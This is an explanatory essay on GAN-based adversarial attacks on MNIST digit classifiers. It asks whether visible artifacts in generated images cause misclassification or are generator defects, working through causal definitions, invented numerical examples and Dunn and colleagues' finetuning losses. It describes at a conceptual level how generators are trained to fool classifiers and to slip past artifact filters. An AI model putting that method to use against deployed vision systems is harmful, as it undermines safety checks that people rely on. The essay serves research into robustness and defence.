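# Are the Visible Artifacts in Generated Adversarial Images Needed to Fool the Classifier, or Are They Failures of GAN Training?

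## How a generator is made to fool a classifier, and the flaws seen in its images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one of them, the generator, can produce new images resembling a given collection, such as handwritten digits or faces. Since about 2017, researchers have also used GANs to attack image classifiers. They either train the generator to produce images that people read correctly and a classifier gets wrong, or search its possible outputs for such images. Many of these images have visible flaws, such as stray white pixels or distorted strokes. The flaws may be what fools the classifier, or they may be ordinary defects from a generator that does not make images very well.

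### Classifiers and small perturbations

An image classifier takes in an image's pixel values and outputs a score for each class. Much of the work on this question uses MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. An MNIST classifier takes in 784 pixel values and outputs ten scores, one for each digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. Many classifiers rescale the scores so that they add up to one, and researchers then call each score the classifier's confidence in that class.

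To fool a classifier, an attacker has to push the margin above zero. The margin is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. If an image of a 3 gets 4.1 for "3", 2.6 for "8" and less for everything else, the margin is −1.5 and the classifier is correct. The classifier under attack, called the target classifier, is already trained and stays fixed throughout.

The classic attack makes a slight change to an image that the classifier labels correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs formed by applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to images from the dataset, so that the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. A perturbation is the change added to the image. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains how an attacker finds one.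 Training a network means calculating how each of its parameters should change to reduce its error. The same calculation, applied to the pixels instead, shows how each pixel should change to increase the error. The simplest version of the attack changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of these networks. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, shifting each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 784 pixels, a shift of 0.1 changes the score by 78.4 times the average absolute weight, even though each pixel moves by only a tenth of its range.

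The attacker keeps the perturbation small so that everyone can assume the image still shows the same thing. Three measures of size are common. *Generating Realistic Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs using Dual-Objective GAN Training* (Dunn, Melham and Kroening, 2019) gives the typical values below, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, typically about 0.1.
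- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, typically about 1.5.
- The l0 norm is the number of pixels changed, by however much, typically under 40.

### Adversarial examples without a size limit

A real attacker need not stay close to an existing image. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give the example of a stop sign. An attacker could perturb an existing sign by putting stickers on it, or make a new sign with a different font and size that drivers still recognise but a classifier does not. The new sign has no original to compare it with, so the definition of an adversarial example needs another way to establish what the image shows.

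Song and colleagues define an "oracle" o, a function that assigns the correct label to an image and stands for human judgment. If f is the classifier, an unrestricted adversarial example is any image x in the oracle's domain for which o(x) ≠ f(x). This domain covers only images that look realistic to people, so an image that people can read but would never take for a real one does not strictly qualify.

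In their experiments, the oracle was the majority vote of five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers labelled each image, or pressed "N/A" if it looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. On genuine MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time, so it is a good stand-in for the correct label. It is a weaker check on realism, since a worker who sees a slightly odd 3 will probably still press "3".

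Dunn and colleagues separate the two requirements. They define an unrestricted adversarial input as any input for which the network's output is incorrect, where the true label is the one a reasonable person would assign. The input need not be realistic, which they define as being hard for people to reliably tell from the images in the dataset. If a classifier labels a clear 3 with a blob in the corner as an 8, the image is an unrestricted adversarial input under this looser definition, even though nobody would mistake it for a scan of someone's handwriting. The looser definition suits the question of flaws better because it includes images with visible flaws.

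It also admits many images that make no visual sense. Dunn and colleagues imagine a small picture of a bicycle fixed in one corner of a 240-by-240 image, with every other pixel free to take any value. That gives roughly 10 to the power of 135,000 images, nearly all of them nonsense apart from the bicycle, and a classifier robust in this sense must not label any of them a bird. The example refers to a contest. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed it, and an attack succeeds if every human judge agrees that the image, realistic or not, unambiguously shows one of the two objects and the classifier confidently labels it as the other.

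Generated images can lie far outside the usual perturbation limits. Dunn and colleagues picked ten of their generated digits that looked like the training images and measured the distance from each to every training image. The smallest distances were 508 changed pixels, 3.28 in l2 and 0.838 in l-infinity.

### How a GAN works, and two ways to attack with one

A GAN has two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers (the noise) into an image, and different noise gives a different image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and learns to tell them apart.

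Each network has a loss, a number that training reduces. The discriminator's loss falls as it gets better at separating real images from generated ones. The generator's loss falls as the discriminator mistakes generated images for real ones. The generator learns only from a signal passed back through the discriminator, which indicates what changes would make its images pass as real more easily. It never compares its images with real ones directly. In the original design, the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real. Song et al. and Dunn et al. both used a later variant, the Wasserstein GAN, which outputs an unbounded score instead and trains more stably.

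An attacker also needs to control what the image shows. A conditional GAN gives the generator noise and an intended label, which is the digit that people should see. To train the generator to draw that digit, both groups added an auxiliary classifier, which trains alongside the discriminator and predicts the class of each image. The generator's loss then also falls when this prediction matches the intended label. The auxiliary classifier is separate from the target classifier, which the attacker wants to fool.

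Conditioning lets the attacker count apparent successes automatically, by checking whether the target classifier's answer differs from the intended label. This count can include failed attacks, because the generator can draw the wrong digit. If the intended label is 3 but the generator draws an 8, the classifier is right to answer 8. Human labelling identifies these failures. In Dunn and colleagues' main experiment, where any wrong answer counted, people saw the intended digit in 80% of the apparent successes.

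An attacker can leave a trained generator unchanged and search for noise inputs that produce images the target classifier gets wrong, as Song and colleagues did. Or the attacker can keep training the generator with an added reward for fooling the target classifier, so that it produces fooling images far more often. Dunn and colleagues call this second method adversarial finetuning.

In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) also retrain a finished generator, while penalising it for moving far from the images it used to make. *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net* (2019) describes another generator trained to turn noise directly into images that fool a classifier. Wang and colleagues use "unrestricted" only for images found by search and call their own "non-constrained". The definitions above cover both kinds of image, since they set no condition on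 how an image is made.

### What the flaws look like

An artifact is a visible feature of a generated image that real images of that class do not have. Reports of artifacts in handwritten digits are fairly consistent, though mostly informal. *ManiGen* (2020) presents a generator that makes adversarial images without access to the classifier's internals, and compares its digits with those from a standard perturbation attack. ManiGen's 4, 1, 3 and 6 contain more white noise pixels than the attack's, but are still easy to read. Wang and colleagues compare images from their retrained generator with images from Song's search, and put red borders around the unrealistic ones from both. They judge their own digits slightly more realistic than Song's, citing 0 and 3 as examples.

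In the published reviews from NIPS 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, an anonymous referee of *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* wrote that Song's digits "looked tampered with (or at least clearly distorted)". The referee also mentioned digits with a "fuzzed background", but those came from a perturbation attack with an unusually high size limit, not from the GAN.

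Tests with human judges support these impressions. When Song and colleagues showed people a generated digit beside a real one, people picked out the generated one 77–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dunn and colleagues placed one generated digit among nine real ones, and the judges failed to find it about half the time. They would have missed a perfectly realistic digit 90% of the time. These figures measure how noticeable the images are as a whole, but not which feature gave an image away or whether that feature was related to the classifier's mistake.

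An odd-looking change can be natural variation rather than an artifact. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017), which describes an early GAN-based attack, shows a digit that a simple network misclassifies as a 2. The attack changes the digit's strokes, without the random-looking noise of a perturbation attack. If people sometimes write the digit that way, the altered strokes are just unusual handwriting.

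The NIPS referee suspected that distortions are easy to see in MNIST digits because the images are so simple, and that they might be less visible against a richer background. Dunn and colleagues make a similar conjecture about more complex datasets. If they are right, photographs could contain just as many artifacts with fewer people noticing them.

### Two explanations, and why the difference matters

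One possible explanation is that the artifacts themselves cause the misclassification. The attack favours images with a blob or noisy pixels because the target classifier responds to these features by raising the score of a wrong class, and removing them would restore the correct classification. Dunn and colleagues take this possibility seriously for retrained generators, where the reward for fooling the classifier can conflict with the reward for realism.

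The other explanation is that the generator is imperfect. GANs not trained to fool a target classifier also produce artifacts. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) reports them in 17% to 41% of one ordinary GAN's images, depending on the dataset. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential Training of GANs Against GAN Classifiers Reveals Correlated Knowledge Gaps*, treat them as a sign of what GAN training fails to learn. If so, something else in the image would cause the classifier's mistake, perhaps the shape of a stroke or a pattern too faint for people to notice, and a better generator could fool the classifier with clean images. Both explanations can be right, each about different flaws, even within one image.

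What a successful attack reveals about the classifier depends on whether the artifacts are needed to fool it or are failures of GAN training. Dunn and colleagues set out to generate realistic test cases, which expose faults that a system could plausibly encounter in use. If a classifier fails only when a digit has a white blob beside it, and such blobs never appear in real scans, ordinary users will not trigger the fault. If the blob is incidental, the classifier probably has the same weakness on realistic digits, which is more serious.

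Even the first result would not make the images harmless. Song and colleagues argue that any input that fools a classifier without confusing people is a potential security threat, and an attacker who can submit any image to an unattended system has little reason to care whether it looks natural. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds that these failures matter even without attackers, because a classifier that fails on constructed images has learned something other than the category its designers intended.

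The answer also matters for defence, because a filter, human or automatic, could reject images with visible flaws before they reach the classifier. Dunn and colleagues point out that a classifier robust to all realistic adversarial inputs would be safe to deploy if a person checked that each input looked plausibly natural. Brown and colleagues' contest similarly lets a classifier abstain on any suspicious input, provided that it still classifies 80% of a set of clean images correctly. A filter that reliably catches the artifacts will stop the attack if the attack cannot work without them, but if they result only from poor training, the filter will work only until somebody trains a better generator.

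## What it means for an artifact to be essential

Suppose a generated 3 has a white blob beside it and the target classifier labels the image as an 8. Someone who calls the blob essential might mean only that this image would not fool the classifier without it. Or they might mean that this generator cannot fool the classifier without blobs, or that nobody could fool the classifier with a clean image. These claims are in order of increasing strength, and each needs different evidence.

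### Necessary, sufficient and avoidable artifacts

m(x) is the margin of an image x, where the correct class is the one people see in the image. The classifier is wrong when m(x) is above zero. The margin gives three definitions.

- An artifact is necessary in an image x if m(x) > 0 but m(x′) < 0, where x′ is the same image with clean pixels in place of the artifact and everything else unchanged.
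- An artifact is sufficient in an image y if m(y) < 0 but m(y′) > 0, where y′ is y with the artifact copied into it.
- An artifact is avoidable if a different generator, or the same one trained differently, can make images that lack it, that people read as the intended label, and for which m > 0.

Anyone who can run the classifier can check necessity or sufficiency by comparing its outputs on two images. Avoidability is harder to check because it concerns generators that may not exist yet. One generator that fools the classifier without the artifact proves that the artifact is avoidable, but failing to build one is only weak evidence that the artifact is unavoidable.

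Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give similar definitions for the pixels behind any classification, right or wrong. They call a set of pixels sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer after they mask every other pixel by replacing it with a preset value. A set is necessary if masking only that set changes the answer. In both cases the set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the definition. The replacement values can also come from a second image, which transplants the chosen pixels onto that image.

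They also separate pixels that are sufficient against one background from those that are sufficient against every background in a chosen set. The same distinction applies to artifacts. A blob that adds 1.5 to the margin will fool the classifier when copied into a digit with a margin of −1, but not into one with a margin of −4. Calling the blob sufficient therefore means little unless we specify the images, and success across a large sample is much better evidence than success in one.

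Whether an artifact is necessary or sufficient to fool a classifier also depends on the classifier. Song and colleagues generated digits that fooled an adversarially trained MNIST network, one whose training had included perturbed images to make it more robust. They then tested other networks on the digits that people had confirmed as legitimate. A network with the same architecture but ordinary training labelled 95.1% of these digits correctly, so whatever fooled the first network, artifact or not, was rarely enough to fool the second.

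A yes-or-no definition leaves out how much an artifact contributes. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this directly for perturbation attacks on photographs. It divided each adversarial image into 13-by-13-pixel squares, removed the perturbation from one square at a time, and recorded how far the correct class's score rose and how far the score of the attacker's chosen class fell. The two changes add up to the fall in the margin as long as the chosen class remains the strongest wrong class.

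The same arithmetic works for a blob. Suppose an image of a "3" scores 5.0 for "8" and 3.0 for "3" with the blob, and 3.8 and 3.3 without it. Removing the blob reduces the margin by 1.5, from 2.0 to 0.5, because the score for "8" falls by 1.2 and the score for "3" rises by 0.3. The blob therefore has an effect, but it is not necessary, since the classifier is still wrong without it.

An artifact can also weaken the attack. Xu and colleagues set negative contributions to a small positive number because they were looking for regions that helped the attacker. Kelly and Chockler show that negative contributions occur in ordinary classification. For one photograph of a washbasin, the classifier gave the correct answer with a confidence of about 0.76 from a subset of the pixels, but only 0.6 from the whole photograph, so the remaining pixels lowered its confidence. If a flaw in a generated digit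 lowers the margin in this way, the image would fool the classifier more strongly without the flaw.

### When two artifacts can replace each other

Suppose a generated 3 would have a margin of −1 without artifacts, but it has a white blob and a patch of noisy pixels, and each adds 1.5 to the margin. These numbers are invented. If the effects are additive, the margin of the whole image is −1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = +2, so the classifier is wrong.

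Removing either the blob or the noise alone leaves a margin of +0.5. The classifier is still wrong, so neither artifact is necessary. Removing both brings the margin back to −1, and the classifier is right, so the pair is necessary. Copying either artifact alone into the clean digit raises the margin from −1 to +0.5, so each is sufficient. A researcher who removed one artifact at a time would find that the classifier's answer never changed, and might wrongly conclude that the artifacts did not contribute to the mistake.

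*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) analyses a forest fire with the same structure. An arsonist drops a lit match, lightning strikes a tree, and either alone would have burned down the forest. Under the usual legal test, something is a cause of the fire only if the fire would not have happened without it. Neither the match nor the lightning passes, because the other would have been enough. Under Halpern's definition, the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is part of it. Earlier versions of the definition count each as a cause in its own right. The definitions differ only in what they call a cause, since everyone accepts that the forest would burn with either one and survive with neither.

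Halpern contrasts this with a fire that needs both the match and the lightning, in which case each passes the test. Small changes to the invented numbers produce that case and others.

| Margin of the clean digit | Artifacts | Margin with all of them | Margin with one removed | Margin with only one | Each artifact is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | one, adding 1.5 | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | necessary and sufficient |
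| −1 | two, adding 1.5 each | +2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | sufficient but not necessary |
| −2 | two, adding 1.5 each | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | necessary but not sufficient |
| −1 | ten, adding 0.6 each | +5 | +4.4 | −0.4 | neither |

The case with ten artifacts could easily arise in digits with many stray white pixels. Removing any one of these pixels from the flawed image, or adding it to the clean one, doesn't change the classifier's answer. Yet the ten pixels together account for the whole mistake, and correcting it would require removing nine of them.

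If the clean digit already has a margin of +1, the classifier is wrong with or without the blob. Adding the same blob to a digit the classifier gets right may still be enough to fool it. A successful transplant therefore shows that an artifact can fool the classifier, but not that it was needed in the image it came from.

In real classifiers, the effect of one feature can depend on which others are present. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels in a photograph of a ladybug that was enough for a standard network to output "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph (10 according to the figure, 20 according to the text) changed the output to "newt", although the network labelled the complete photograph correctly. Two artifacts might also cancel each other out, or fool the classifier only in combination. To be certain, a researcher would have to test every combination,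 which takes four images for two artifacts and 1,024 for ten.

### One image, one generator or every attack

So far, the question has been whether an artifact is essential to one image. Philosophers call causation in a specific case actual causality. Halpern's example is the claim that David's heavy smoking for 30 years caused his cancer last year. A claim about a generator is more like the general claim that smoking causes cancer. An artifact is essential to a trained generator if the generator cannot fool the classifier without it, whatever noise it receives. A researcher can only sample many fooling images and count how many stop fooling the classifier when the artifact is removed.

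The broadest claim is that artifacts are essential to any attack on the classifier, meaning that no image that is both realistic and easy to read can fool it, however the image is made. This claim covers every possible image, including those that no existing generator can produce.

An artifact can be essential to one image without being essential to the generator that made it. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images of digits that fool the classifier, and 50 depend on a blob while 950 depend on an unusual but natural stroke. The blob is necessary in those 50 images, but the generator could still fool the classifier with the other 950. An artifact can also be essential to one generator without being essential to every attack. One generator might fool the classifier only with blobs, while another does so with slanted handwriting.

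The inference mostly holds in the other direction. If no realistic image fools the classifier, then every fooling image must have at least one artifact, and replacing all its artifacts with convincing clean pixels must correct the classifier's answer. But a generator could use blobs in some images and a fuzzy background in others, in which case artifacts in general would be essential even though no particular kind was.

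This makes the broadest claim easy to refute and hard to confirm. One realistic image that fools the classifier disproves it, while any number of flawed ones leaves open the possibility that somebody will find a clean one. For example, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that alter photographs without a limit on the size of the change, three by recolouring them and three with diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. In all, 346 people rated real and altered photographs on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". All six attacks failed the test, which required their images to score, on average, within 0.2 points of the real ones.

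The target network was trained to resist small perturbations, so the attacks had to make fairly large changes. All six methods failed to fool it invisibly, which is some reason to suspect that doing so is difficult. It may still be possible, because all six methods could have avoidable weaknesses. The ratings also do not show whether the changes people noticed were the ones that fooled the network.

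### Four hypotheses

There are four main ways to explain an artifact in an image that fools the classifier.

1. Unavoidable artifacts: no realistic image fools this classifier, so any successful attack has to include artifacts of some kind.
2. Avoidable reliance: this generator uses the artifact to fool the classifier, but it could have managed without it.
3. Ordinary defect: the artifact is a flaw of the kind that any generator might produce, and it has no effect on the classifier's answer.
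4. Side effect: training or searching for images that fool the classifier made the images worse, but the resulting flaw does not help to fool it.

An artifact can therefore be both essential and a failure of training. This is the case under avoidable reliance, where the image needs the artifact to fool the classifier, and perhaps every adversarial image this generator can make needs it too, but a better-trained generator would have found a clean way to fool the classifier. Training can settle on a solution that relies on artifacts simply because it was the easiest to reach. Only unavoidable artifacts are essential without being a failure of training. Ordinary defects and side effects are failures of training that the image doesn't need to fool the classifier.

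Avoidable reliance, ordinary defects and side effects each describe a particular artifact, so more than one can apply to the same image. The hypothesis of unavoidable artifacts describes the classifier, so even if it is true, an individual smudge can still play no part in fooling the classifier, provided that something else in the image fools it.

The four tests in the table can help tell the hypotheses apart. The first test replaces all of the image's artifacts at once, because removing them one at a time can miss artifacts that substitute for each other. A "better generator" is one that makes fewer artifacts in general and has been trained, with equal effort, to fool the same classifier.

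| Hypothesis | Restoring clean pixels | Transplanting the artifact into an image the classifier gets right | Comparing with an unattacked generator | Using a better generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable artifacts | The answer becomes correct | The margin rises, often enough to make the answer wrong | Any of its images that fool the classifier also have artifacts | Images that fool the classifier still have artifacts |
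| Avoidable reliance | The answer becomes correct | The margin rises, often enough to make the answer wrong | The artifact is usually rarer, unless the attack exploits an existing defect | Clean images fool the classifier |
| Ordinary defect | The answer stays wrong | The margin hardly changes | The artifact is about as common | Clean images fool the classifier |
| Side effect | The answer stays wrong | The margin hardly changes | The artifact is rarer | Clean images fool the classifier |

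Restoring pixels is the most informative first test. If the classifier still gets the restored image wrong and the image looks realistic, then fooling this classifier doesn't require artifacts, and there is no need to train a better generator to show it. If the classifier gets the restored image right, the artifacts matter in this image, but the test can't show whether another generator could avoid them. Showing that they are avoidable would then take a generator that fools the classifier without them.

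The transplant predictions are less strict, because an artifact that fools the classifier in one digit may need another artifact with it, as in the example with ten stray pixels, or may only work beside a particular stroke. A rise in the margin across many images would still be evidence that the artifact has an effect, even if few of the classifier's answers change.

Comparing generators mainly helps to distinguish an ordinary defect from a side effect. For adversarial finetuning, the natural comparison is with the same generator before finetuning. If blobs appear in 5% of its images before finetuning and 60% afterwards, finetuning caused most of them, but they may not help to fool the classifier. If they appear in 60% both times, finetuning did not cause them, but the attack may still use them to fool the classifier, so the comparison cannot replace the pixel tests.

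When an attacker only searches a finished generator, as Song and colleagues did, the useful comparison is instead between the images the search finds and random outputs of the same generator. The target classifier cannot have changed which images the generator is able to produce, but the search can still move towards noise inputs that produce flaws such as blobs. If it does, those flaws will be more common among the images it finds than among the random outputs.

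In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, another version of their paper on adversarial finetuning, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) compared digits from a finetuned generator with digits from one that had only ordinary training. The ordinary generator fooled the classifier far less often, but among the images the classifier got wrong, the two generators' digits were about equally realistic.

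This comparison doesn't rule out side effects, even though finetuning did not seem to make the images worse. The ordinary generator's misclassified digits may well have been among its worst, and finetuning could have lowered the quality of typical images to that level without the comparison revealing it. The judges also assessed whole images, so the result doesn't show whether any particular artifact became more common.

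### When people no longer see the intended label

All four hypotheses assume that people still see the intended label. A severe flaw can change the label they see, as when a generator given the label 1 adds a long bar at the top and people see a 7. If the classifier also outputs 7, the image is not adversarial.

Fazlija and colleagues use three separate conditions to define an unrestricted adversarial example, and their definition covers only altered versions of existing images. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, the classifier must give it a different label, and people must not find the image noticeably more modified than real ones. An artifact like the blob violates only the third condition, but the bar on the 1 violates the first, and fooling the classifier doesn't make up for that.

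This problem is common for some digits. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit to attack a classifier with a certified defence, which gives a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. The classifier's answer differed from the intended label every time. People saw the intended digit in 94.2% of the images meant as 0 but only 57.3% of those meant as 1. Against another certified classifier, the figure for 1 was 48.3%.

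Not all of the remaining images were harmless. If the intended label is 1 but people see a 7 and the classifier outputs 2, the classifier is still wrong, even though the generator did not draw the intended digit. If people cannot make out any digit, there is no correct class and so no margin to calculate.

Drawing errors can also look like necessary artifacts. Suppose a researcher calculates the margin of the barred 1 using the intended label. The classifier strongly favours "7", so the margin is +3. Replacing the bar with black background leaves a clear 1, which the classifier labels correctly, and the margin drops to −2. The bar looks necessary because removing it changed the classifier's answer, but it also changed the digit shown, and the classifier was right both times. For the same reason, copying the bar into another 1 would make it look sufficient. To rule this out, people have to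 label the image both before and after the change.

The same check matters when comparing generators. Dunn and colleagues found that, when any wrong answer from the classifier counted as a success, people saw the intended digit in 66% of the ordinary generator's apparent successes, compared with 80% after finetuning. Anyone looking for artifacts in the ordinary generator's apparent successes would first have to set aside the roughly one third that people did not read as intended, or they would count drawing errors as flaws that fool the classifier.

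## How training for two goals at once can leave artifacts behind

Adversarial finetuning trains a generator to make images that both pass as real to the discriminator and fool the target classifier. Dunn and colleagues treat the conflict between these two goals as a central difficulty in both versions of their paper on the method, released in May and October 2019. In the May version, they suggest how this conflict could leave an artifact in nearly every image a generator makes.

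### The two losses

Dunn and colleagues use the ordinary GAN loss as their realism loss. It is the sum of −d(x) and the auxiliary classifier's term, where d(x) is the Wasserstein discriminator's score for an image x. The score is higher for images that look more real.

The discriminator's loss is its average score on generated images minus its average score on real ones, plus a penalty that stops the score from changing too sharply between similar images. The penalty is calculated at points on straight lines between real and generated images. At each point, it is ten times the squared difference between the slope of the score and 1. If the penalty works as intended, two images that are 0.5 apart in the l2 norm can differ by at most about 0.5 in score.

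The second loss, the fooling loss, comes from the target classifier and has two forms. Here f(x)_c is the classifier's score for class c, y is the intended label, and t is a class the attacker chooses.

- Untargeted, for an attacker who wants any wrong answer: f(x)_y minus the highest score among the other classes.
- Targeted, for an attacker who wants the answer t: the highest score among the classes other than t, minus f(x)_t.

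The untargeted loss is the margin with its sign reversed, as long as people see the intended label. If an image of a 3 scores 4.1 for "3", 2.6 for "8" and 0.5 for "7", its untargeted loss is 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5. An attacker who wants the answer "7" would use the targeted loss, which is 4.1 − 0.5 = 3.6. Either loss drops below zero when the classifier gives an answer the attacker wants.

Drawing the wrong digit can also lower either loss, and only the auxiliary classifier's term discourages it. If the fooling loss outweighs the realism loss during training, the images can therefore become less realistic and stop showing the intended digit.

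### Why adding the losses together fails

The obvious approach is to add the two losses and train the generator to reduce the total. Dunn and colleagues write that this "cripples training" for two reasons.

One problem is that the summed loss keeps rewarding the generator for fooling the classifier more strongly, even after it has succeeded. Suppose an image already fools the classifier, with a realism loss of 1 and a fooling loss of −3, for a total of −2. If brightening a blob lowers the fooling loss to −5 but raises the realism loss to 2, the total falls to −3, which counts as an improvement even though the image looks worse.

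The other reason is that the two losses push the generator in conflicting directions. The gradient of a loss has one number for each of the generator's parameters and gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step the opposite way. Dunn and colleagues calculated the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at every training step. A cosine of 1 means the same step is best for both goals. At −1, the best step for one goal is the worst for the other, and at 0, a small step towards one barely affects the other.

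When they trained a generator on both losses from a random start, the cosine tended towards −1, which chance can't explain. They note that two random directions would rarely give a cosine larger than 0.001 in size. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between random directions is typically about 1/√n in size, and each of a network's many parameters counts as a dimension.

The conflict was much weaker in a generator that had already been through ordinary GAN training. However, Dunn and colleagues plot only the first 4,000 steps of finetuning, compared with about 1.6 million steps of training from a random start. In one of their runs on handwritten digits, finetuning continued for 45,000 iterations, so the conflict may have grown after the plot ends.

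We should also expect a cosine near −1 whenever training on the sum of two losses settles into a compromise. Training stops making progress when the two losses' gradients add up to zero. This happens when they have equal length and opposite directions, which gives a cosine of exactly −1. A GAN never settles completely, because the discriminator keeps changing, but the same tendency applies.

The measurement therefore shows only a local conflict, meaning that no small change to the generator's current parameters improves both goals. Realistic images that fool the classifier could still exist, but the generator might need quite different parameters to produce them, and its images might get worse on the way there.

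Training for two goals doesn't have to end in such a compromise. If some images satisfied both goals completely, and training could reach them, both gradients could shrink towards zero without opposing each other. Dunn and colleagues contrast their problem with GANs that design molecules, which also have two goals. They see no reason why a step that makes a molecule more like a drug should make it less like a molecule, but they expect conflict with images because making an image adversarial seems likely to make it less realistic.

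### How an artifact could get stuck

In the first version of their paper, Dunn and colleagues illustrate the problem with "a small consistently-included artefact". Their argument has three premises.

1. The generator has come to include a small artifact in its images, and the artifact helps to fool the target classifier.
2. Removing the artifact would make the images worse at fooling the classifier, so the fooling loss would rise.
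3. Strengthening the artifact would make the images easier for the discriminator to recognise as generated, so the realism loss would rise.

Training changes the generator in small steps that reduce the total loss. If any small step would increase the total, the generator stays where it is and the artifact remains. This is called a local optimum because it is better than all nearby points but not necessarily the best overall.

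An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a generator adds a 5-by-5-pixel blob to each digit, with a brightness b between 0 (black, so invisible against the background) and 1 (white). Suppose also that the fooling loss is 1 − 4b and that the blob adds 5b² to the realism loss.

| Brightness of the blob | Fooling loss | Realism loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
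| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The sum is lowest at a brightness of 0.4, so training would leave the blob there. Raising the brightness slightly from that point lowers the fooling loss at a rate of 4 and raises the realism loss at the same rate, so the cosine between the two losses' gradients is again −1. The blob is also brighter than necessary, since any brightness above 0.25 would fool the classifier.

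Now suppose the generator could instead fool the classifier using a slanted stroke and no blob, with a fooling loss of −0.6 and a realism loss of 0.1. The sum would be −0.5, much better than 0.2. But a half-slanted stroke might look malformed without yet fooling the classifier, so the first steps towards this solution would increase the sum. Training would then never reach it, and the blob would be a case of avoidable reliance.

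The least obvious part of the argument is why the artifact would persist despite the discriminator. If every generated digit has a blob in the same place and no real digit does, the blob perfectly separates generated digits from real ones, and a discriminator should quickly learn to use it.

Artifacts may survive training because there is a limit on how sharply the discriminator's score can change. If a faint blob changes an image by 0.5 in the l2 norm, the discriminator can lower the image's score by at most about 0.5, even if the blob always reveals that the image is generated. An ordinary classifier has no such limit, so the same blob might raise the margin by 3. Training could then preserve a small artifact because it lowers the discriminator's score only slightly but fools the classifier effectively. This explanation applies to the Wasserstein GANs in these experiments and might not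 carry over to a GAN whose discriminator score can change more sharply.

This is still a thought experiment, because Dunn and colleagues did not isolate an artifact in their generator's images or measure its effect on either network. The gradient measurement is consistent with their argument, but it would look much the same if the compromise involved slightly misshapen strokes throughout the image rather than a distinct artifact.

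Anyone with a finetuned generator could test the argument by finding a flaw that recurs across many images, then dimming and brightening it slightly while recording both losses. If the argument is right, dimming the flaw should raise the fooling loss and brightening it should raise the realism loss. Readers can look for flaws that appear during finetuning in the second version of the paper, which shows the generator's images from the same noise inputs before finetuning and at five later stages, up to 45,000 iterations.

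The same conflict could also produce flaws that do nothing to fool the classifier. A generator uses the same parameters for all its images. If training changes some of them to bend one stroke of a 3 and mislead the classifier, the change may also smudge another part of the 3 or roughen the edges of every 8. Training can correct these side effects only as the discriminator learns to recognise them, so they remain until then.

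### Reducing the conflict

Dunn and colleagues changed the starting point, the way the losses combine, and how often the generator trains to fool the classifier.

They start with a generator that has already learned to draw realistic digits. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images. This part is often called the data manifold. Adversarial images seem to exist close to almost any point in the whole space, so a generator that starts on or near the manifold has a better chance of finding images that are both realistic and adversarial. The authors judged that pretraining produced better-looking images, and it also weakened the conflict between the gradients.

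This reasoning implies that the generator's images will be close to the manifold, but not that they will be on it. A digit with ten faint stray pixels is very close to a realistic digit, but real scans may never look like that. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the first version of their paper. The fooling loss pulls the generator away from the original distribution of images and the discriminator pulls it back, so the generated images are near that distribution but not necessarily in it.

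They contrast finetuning with Song and colleagues' method, which searches a finished generator. If the generator has learned the distribution well, the search finds unusual examples within that distribution. Finetuning has an advantage when the classifier makes almost no mistakes on such examples, because it can produce images outside the distribution. But this also lets it introduce artifacts that the original generator would almost never have produced.

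Their next change replaces the sum of the two losses with a product:

finetuning loss = s(realism loss) × s(fooling loss)

where s(l) = 1 + exp(l) if l is 0 or less, and s(l) = 2 + l if l is above 0. The two pieces meet smoothly, since both equal 2 and have a slope of 1 at l = 0. Above zero, s falls steadily as the loss falls. Below zero it flattens out towards 1, so further reductions bring less and less reward.

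For example, suppose an image has a realism loss of 1 and a fooling loss of 2. Then s(1) = 3 and s(2) = 4, so the product is 12. Reducing the fooling loss by 0.1 reduces the product by 0.3, so the push to fool the classifier has a strength of 3. By the same calculation, the push toward realism has a strength of 4. If the fooling loss then drops to −3 while the realism loss stays at 1, s(−3) is 1 + exp(−3), or about 1.05, and the product is about 3.15. The table shows how the two pushes change as the fooling loss drops.

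| Fooling loss | Product | Push to fool the classifier | Push for realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 | 4.10 | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| −3 | 3.15 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

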